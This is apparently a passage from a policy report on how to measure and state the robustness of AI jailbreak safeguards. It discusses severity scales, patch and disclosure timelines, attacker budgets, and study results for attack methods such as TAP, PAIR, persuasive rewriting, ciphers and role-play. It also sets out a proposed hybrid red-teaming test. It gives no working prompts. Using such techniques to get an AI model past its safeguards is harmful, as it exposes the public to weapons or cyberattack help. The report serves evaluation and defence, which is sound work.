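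Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, scores finding a jailbreak separately from reusing it. "Ease of weaponization" measures how much effort and skill someone who already has the technique needs to use it. "Discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can get the technique. A public jailbreak gets the highest score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. Publishing a jailbreak can therefore raise its severity even though the model hasn't changed. The scale has no separate score for how long a jailbreak will keep working, but assessors can raise the final rating if no fix is likely soon.

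*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes a similar measure called diffusion. It ranges from attacks that a single sophisticated team can reproduce to attacks whose full prompt is public.

### Turning to a weaker model

An attacker only needs to break a model that is good enough for the task, which may not be the best-defended one. Davies says that models with downloadable weights are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. If a closed model takes 40 hours to break, an open one would take about 2 hours 40 minutes at that ratio. The attacker would then need to spend the 40 hours only on tasks that the open model can't do.

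Attackers also avoid most of the burdens described above when they target open models. A developer can't ban someone who runs the model on their own computer, and can't patch copies that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak for such a copy can keep working indefinitely. Closed models also differ widely from one another, as FAR.AI's price estimates showed.

Amazon's researchers reported a technique that, in one case, got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5, and all of them could do it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, getting past Fable 5's safeguards gained the attacker nothing on that task.

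Anthropic's draft scale scores a jailbreak's "capability gain" against tools that are already available. One example is a hypothetical model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The protection that safeguards provide can end when someone releases an open model that does the same harmful task, and no test of the safeguards can detect this. A system that takes 40 hours to break today may still take 40 hours a year from now, after such a model has been released.

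### How quickly developers patch

There is little public evidence on patch times, and the best-dated case is unusual. Within 18 days of the export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique reported by Amazon more than 99 per cent of the time. The fix took longer if counted from the original report. Few jailbreaks get so much attention from a developer, and Anthropic had already made this one unusable by taking the model offline. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

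OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 give a looser estimate of how long fixes take. Four private red-teaming organisations got access on 3 June, and OpenAI says it had mitigated all their findings by the launch on 9 July. If so, no fix took longer than about five weeks, and some may have taken a day.

Patches don't always last. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), jailbreak detectors trained at one point in time did poorly against newer attacks. Broader repairs may hold up better. When government testers found a universal jailbreak that evaded Anthropic's detection methods, the company restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack rather than only that example. It patched some of the testers' other findings individually.

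In a slower case, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws, took up two jailbreaks that worked on many companies' services with almost identical wording. *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services for the first and seven for the second, so one discovery could be reused across most of the market. CERT/CC began notifying companies on 6 March 2025, reached X on 8 April, and published its note 50 days after the first notifications. According to the note, various companies had responded and changed their services, but it includes a statement only from DeepSeek and gives no dates for any fix.

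### Where disclosure fails

Developers can't start patching a jailbreak until they learn of it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, argue that outside researchers often have no good way to report one. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

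Google prefers reports made through its products because it says fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried reporting this way and found nowhere to describe the method that produced a harmful answer. They also dispute Google's reasoning, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both views have some support. Anthropic's June fix shows that a developer can stop a specific technique in weeks, but the AI Security Institute expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones OpenAI had just fixed.

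OpenAI and Anthropic accept reports of jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons through bounty programs that require secrecy agreements. Keeping a jailbreak secret until it is fixed is sensible because it limits how many people can reuse it. However, the agreements still apply after the fix and don't clearly allow the finder to warn other developers. A jailbreak that works on five services could therefore stop working on one after two days but keep working on the other four for many months.

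Each developer also grades reports itself, often by criteria it doesn't publish, and has a reason to play down the severity. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids some of these problems. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic.

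Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a remedy in two steps. Developers should first narrow their confidentiality agreements, publish their grading criteria, accept reports all year and regularly share jailbreak data with each other. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them by a common standard, and alert every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. Researchers would keep their findings private for a limited period while developers worked on a fix, and could then publish and collect a reward. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each model's fixes took, which is not available now.

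CNAS would give much of this work to the US government. Under its plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and assess its severity. A government can put more pressure on a developer than a clearinghouse can, as the June export controls showed.

An independent body would depend on developers choosing to cooperate. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process. CERT/CC lists seven companies as notified in its 2025 case, and six of them have no statement on record.

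## How to state a robustness claim

A robustness claim is a statement that a system resists a specified kind of attacker up to a specified amount of effort. Developers rarely publish a complete one, so governments and customers have to judge safeguards from a success rate or a number of hours alone. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, government officials feared that people could get around the model's safeguards. The officials had to improvise, and concerns about the safeguards passed through informal channels.

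### Which attacker to assume

Researchers disagree about how strong an attacker the claim should cover. Nasr and colleagues, who broke twelve published defences, think a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who knows how the defence works and has no artificial limit on computing power. They compare this with cryptography, where a good system is secure because breaking it would take more computing than current technology can supply. A defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours lacks that protection. Limiting the attacker can also mislead testers, because almost any defence looks strong against a weak enough attack.

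The first argument for assuming a limited attacker is the purpose of safeguards. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper wants to stop novices with less than $30,000, so the paper measures how much the safeguards slow such people down. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, likewise treats misuse risk as depending partly on attackers' motives, resources and constraints. Also, if every system eventually breaks, a test with no limits on the attacker can't distinguish a model that takes ten minutes to break from one that takes seven hours.

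The two sides are closer on computing power than they seem. A hundred GPUs running for 24 hours at $2 per GPU hour cost $4,800, which Clymer and colleagues' novice could afford. The novice is more likely to lack the skill to write the attack, but won't need that skill once somebody publishes a working tool. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

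The right assumption about the attacker depends on the decision. Researchers who want to know whether a defence works in principle should assume the strongest attacker, and so should a company that plans to depend on one defence for years or expects attacks from a hostile state. A company deciding whether to launch a model next month only needs to know whether the people it worries about would get through before it could respond, which depends on their effort.

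But whatever the testers intended, they stop at some point, and a defence that survives has withstood only that much effort. Nasr and colleagues themselves point out that experiments can't prove a defence robust and can only fail to break it. Even someone who prefers the unlimited attacker therefore has to report the budget whenever a defence holds.

### 702 harmful answers and no universal jailbreak

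The claim also needs to specify a precise outcome. In June 2026, an automated study confirmed 702 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5. In July, FAR.AI tested the same model and found no universal jailbreaks. These results can both be true because a model can give harmful answers without having a universal jailbreak.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. An open model without refusal training wrote the attacks, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of three judge models rated it harmful.

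| Type of attack | Attempts | Confirmed harmful answers | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, which searches a tree of rewritten requests | 7,826 | 477 | 6.1% |
| PAIR, which rewrites a request after each refusal (unfinished) | 3,766 | 162 | 4.3% |
| Rewriting once with a persuasive framing | 7,826 | 42 | 0.5% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and role-play | 46,956 | 21 | 0.04% |

The 702 are successful attempts, out of about 66,000, and several may concern the same request. TAP attacked each request once, so at least 477 different requests produced a harmful answer. If no two attacks succeeded on the same request, the number was 702. The share of requests that worked was therefore between 6.1 and 9.0 per cent. (The number of queries was much higher than 66,000, because one attempt by TAP or PAIR can involve many.)

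Each of those successes needed only one harmful answer, and TAP and PAIR could tailor the wording to the request. FAR.AI, by contrast, sought a single fixed attack that worked on at least 75 per cent of a domain's requests. Its opening screen required four successes out of eight, which a fixed attack that worked on 6.1 per cent of requests would pass only about once in 1,260 tries.

The subjects also differed. Franco's categories include insults, copyright and bad financial advice as well as physical dangers. Of the 702 harmful answers, 206 fell under bias, harassment and hate speech, the largest group. Only five concerned cybersecurity, the clearest overlap with FAR.AI's domains, although some of Franco's requests for dangerous instructions may also overlap.

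The two studies' results agree where their methods were similar. FAR.AI tried only fixed attacks, and Franco's fixed disguises almost never worked. About 91 per cent of Franco's successes came from TAP and PAIR, which revise an attack based on the model's reply. FAR.AI excluded such methods because of their cost.

Franco concludes that the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is strong wording for a search that failed on 94 per cent of requests, and on 99.6 per cent of those about cybersecurity. FAR.AI's result, however, does not show that Fable 5 will refuse an individual harmful request from someone who keeps rewording it.

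### What existing formats leave out

A benchmark success rate shows how often attacks succeed, but not how much effort they took. A report that participants spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak does include effort, but any lower bound on the effort needed that can be calculated from it is an average over all participants. Newer reporting formats supply some of the missing information.

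Timm and colleagues published FAR.AI's Minimal Standard alongside their leaderboard. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of the listed jailbreak techniques can reliably get it to give practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can reach this level using defences that others have already publicly described and deployed.

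Failing the standard is strong evidence of weak safeguards, because it means that low-effort attacks work and that known defences could have stopped them. Passing is much weaker evidence of strong safeguards, because the standard leaves out adaptive attacks and the graders don't check whether answers are correct. A pass may also come to mean less over time if developers use the same method to generate training data, as Timm and colleagues suggest they could. Nasr and colleagues found that models trained on fixed attacks still failed against new ones.

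Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks rates individual jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Assessors score a jailbreak on capability gain, how many kinds of task it works on, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then add the four scores. If the score for capability gain is zero, the assessment ends at CJS-0. Assessors can't lower the calculated level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

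The scale separates two kinds of expertise that an hours figure combines. A jailbreak might require great skill with language models but no knowledge of hacking, or the reverse. The scale is less good at recording how hard the jailbreak was to find. A jailbreak can score zero for discoverability just because it is secret, so a secret jailbreak that took ten minutes to find can score the same as one that took six months. The scale also applies only to jailbreaks that somebody has found, so a system with no reported jailbreaks has no score.

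### From attacker effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one that converts the effort of jailbreaking into an estimate of harm, and UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces it to a wider audience.

Red-teamers first work through a set of representative harmful requests, and the developer records how much time each person spends evading the safeguards as the answers accumulate. Experts then estimate how many people a year will try to cause the harm (*a*), the average damage from a success (*D*), and how long people are willing to keep trying, which the model describes with a probability density *f*(*t*). The expected annual harm is

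$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt,$$

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that someone who invests time *t* will succeed.

The safeguards affect *p*. Suppose a novice can make *Q* useful requests a day to an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) days. Then

$$p_{\text{guarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unguarded}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

The novice takes longer to reach the same chance of success, and more people will have given up by then. The developer calculates *R* with the guarded model, subtracts the *R* that would exist without the model, and compares the difference with a limit fixed in advance.

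An invented example shows how much the type of jailbreak matters. Suppose a novice's project needs 200 answers and takes 40 days with an unguarded model, at five answers a day. Suppose also that the share of novices still trying after *t* days is e^(−*t*/30), so about 26 per cent would last 40 days. If every answer takes an extra hour of jailbreaking, the project takes 25 more eight-hour days, and only 11 per cent would last that long. If the novice instead spends 40 hours finding a universal jailbreak and uses it for every answer, the project takes only five more days, and 22 per cent would last that long.

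Here, a forty-hour requirement for a universal jailbreak deters many fewer people than a one-hour requirement for a single answer, although it sounds far more impressive. If the novice can download the jailbreak, they face almost no delay.

Clymer and colleagues plan for a sudden failure of the safeguards by simulating one. With their example settings, risk takes three months to rise above the limit, because novices still need time to do the rest of the work. The developer therefore promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if their price falls to a level a novice might pay. This approach doesn't suit attacks that need only a few requests or a few days, since the harm could happen before the developer reacts.

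The estimates are highly uncertain, and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model. It also assumes that the AI system changes only an attacker's time, so it leaves out a hybrid attacker's spending on tools and computing unless someone converts that spending to hours. Developers can't offset these weaknesses by assuming that jailbroken answers will be poor, because Zhu and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy with the most advanced jailbreak.

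### What official guidance asks for

In its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the AI Security Institute recommends five steps. Developers should state what their safeguards must achieve, ideally naming the attackers and assumptions involved. They should then describe the safeguards, gather evidence that these work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are enough. The Institute wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with redactions if necessary. The steps don't set a minimum amount of attacker effort.

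NIST's voluntary draft covers the management of misuse risk, from identifying threats to disclosing how the developer handles them. It concentrates on the risk a model adds to what attackers can already do. It also warns that organisations may be unable to simulate a real attacker's time, resources or specialist knowledge, and that there are few ways to test whether safeguards are adequate under real conditions. A developer that follows the draft should therefore explain how its testers differ from the attackers it expects.

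The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it for safety measures robust enough to withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking.

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* is closer to a reporting format. It calls for standard reports on how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they do. Developers would report separately on each major way they offer a model, because safeguards can differ between access tiers and platforms. They would also report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, because a system that refuses everything would pass any jailbreak test.

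*STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, beginning with chemical and biological benchmarks. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society about what developers should disclose. A standard for safeguard tests could take the same approach, but it would have to cover the attacker in much more detail.

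### A complete claim

A reader can judge a robustness claim, and compare it with others, if it includes seven things:

1. the system, with its version, settings, active safeguards and test dates
2. the outcome that counted as a success, the requests used, and the graders' error rates
3. the attackers' number and skill, and what they knew about the defence
4. their tools, including the time it took to build them
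5. the effort spent, in working hours, elapsed time, queries, money and accounts
6. the result, with both successes and failures and a statistical bound
7. the attacks and conditions that the testers left out

Version numbers matter because a small update can make a model more robust on some tests and less robust on others. A later edition of Franco's paper adds Claude Fable 5.1. Persuasive rewriting worked on 0.42 per cent of requests to Fable 5 and 7.63 per cent of requests to Fable 5.1, but TAP's success rate in the child safety category fell from 10.17 to 5.49 per cent.

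The same comparison shows why a robustness claim should name the attacker's tools. Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer attacking model, so some of the increase may come from a better attacker. Franco thinks the direction of the change is defensible but its exact size is uncertain.

The choice of grader can matter as much as the choice of model. For the later edition, Franco replaced the three judges with five and required four of them to agree. One of the original three had approved 99 to 100 per cent of the replies it saw, so a reply had needed only one more vote to pass. The new panel reduced Fable 5's total from 702 to 620. On TAP and persuasive rewriting together, Fable 5's success rate for the same replies would be 4.45 per cent if one judge's vote were enough and 0.82 per cent if all five had to agree.

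Refusals also complicate the result. Fable 5 returned an empty reply to 44 per cent of those attacks, compared with 24 per cent for Fable 5.1. TAP's success rate was 5.02 per cent against Fable 5 and 8.75 per cent against Fable 5.1, but among attempts that drew a reply, the rates were 9.74 and 12.07 per cent. The claim should give both pairs of figures, because a developer may fairly count an empty reply as a successful defence, while someone who wants to know how the model behaves when it replies needs the second pair.

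### Rewriting a public claim

FAR.AI reports in its summary that its tests produced no safeguard failures on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For Fable 5, Timm and colleagues published much of the detail needed to state the complete claim.

| Part of the claim | FAR.AI's test of Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| System and date | Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API, in the week of 13 July 2026. Medium reasoning in the first round and high reasoning for any candidate that advanced. Chat only. |
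| Outcome | One fixed attack that draws compliant, relevant and detailed answers to at least 75 per cent of the 72 requests in any of five domains. |
| Grader error | The graders wrongly flagged 2.3 per cent of harmless replies and missed 23.6 per cent of jailbreaks, on replies from other models. Rates for Fable 5: **not disclosed**. |
| Attackers | A program that combined components at random, and one experienced red-teamer who couldn't revise an attack after it failed. Their knowledge of Fable 5's safeguards: **not disclosed**. |
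| Tools | 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources. Time spent building them: **not disclosed**. |
| Working hours | **Not disclosed**. |
| Queries | At least 60,000, from 1,500 candidates with 40 requests each. Exact total: **not disclosed**. |
| Money | Total spent on Fable 5: **not disclosed**. |
| Accounts | Number used, number lost and any exemption from bans: **not disclosed**. |
| Result | No universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates or 500 expert ones. With 95 per cent confidence, fewer than 0.3 per cent of such random candidates and 0.6 per cent of such expert candidates would pass the test. |
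| Left out | Attacks that adapt to the target, tasks in which the model acts as an agent, and the accuracy of the answers. |

People labelled 600 replies to check the graders, but all the real jailbreaks among them came from Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The graders' miss rate on a jailbroken Claude model is therefore unknown, which makes the grader figures less reassuring for Fable 5.

In ordinary prose, the claim would be: "In mid-July 2026, none of 1,500 fixed attacks passed a test for working on three-quarters of the requests in any of five dangerous domains. A program or one expert had assembled the attacks from mostly public parts without adapting them to the model." This is much narrower than saying the safeguards did not fail, but readers can see which attackers it covers. The most useful missing figure is the expert's working time, which would have taken very little effort to record.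 Without it, nobody can compare this result with the AI Security Institute's timed tests.

### A test of the hybrid attacker

Even if a claim stated the budget properly, readers would still not know how much an attacker gains by combining people with automated search. A direct test would compare people working by hand, automated search running alone, and people directing the search, with the same targets and the same limits on money, queries and elapsed time for all three.

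A budget of $5,000 per run, for example, would pay for up to 50 hours of manual work at $100 an hour. For the automated search, it would cover queries and computing, and the hybrid team could divide it however it liked. All three would get the same description of the defence, which Nasr and colleagues recommend giving to human testers. All three could also hold equally long conversations, so that nobody would mistake the benefit of extra turns for the benefit of human judgement. The developer would keep the safeguards unchanged throughout, and the graders wouldn't know which group had produced a reply.

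Testers would assign people to the manual and hybrid groups at random, whereas users in the Crucible logs chose their own methods. Each person would attack a given target only once, because lessons from the first attempt would carry over to the second. Testers would need to run the search from scratch several times on each target, since its results can vary widely between runs.

Testers should log the time of every query, the minutes a person spent working, the hours the search ran unattended, and each time a person redirected it. They should report the cost of building the search tool separately and keep every unsuccessful run as a censored result. Survival curves could then show how the chance of a jailbreak grows with money, queries or working time in each group.

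A hybrid team might beat both people alone and automated search alone simply because it has two chances to succeed. To check for this, testers could pair each manual run with a search run on the same target and count how often at least one had succeeded by the time each had used half its budget. Suppose that with $2,500 each, people succeed 30 per cent of the time and the search succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If their successes are independent, at least one of them would succeed 44 per cent of the time, for a total of $5,000. A hybrid team with $5,000 would have to succeed more often than that to show that working together helps.

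Such a test would be expensive. Reliably telling a 40 per cent success rate from a 60 per cent one takes about 100 runs per group, so three groups with a budget of $5,000 per run could cost up to $1.5 million. A budget of $500 per run would lower the maximum to $150,000, but $500 buys only five hours of a person's time, which is too little to learn much about systems that take experts days to break.
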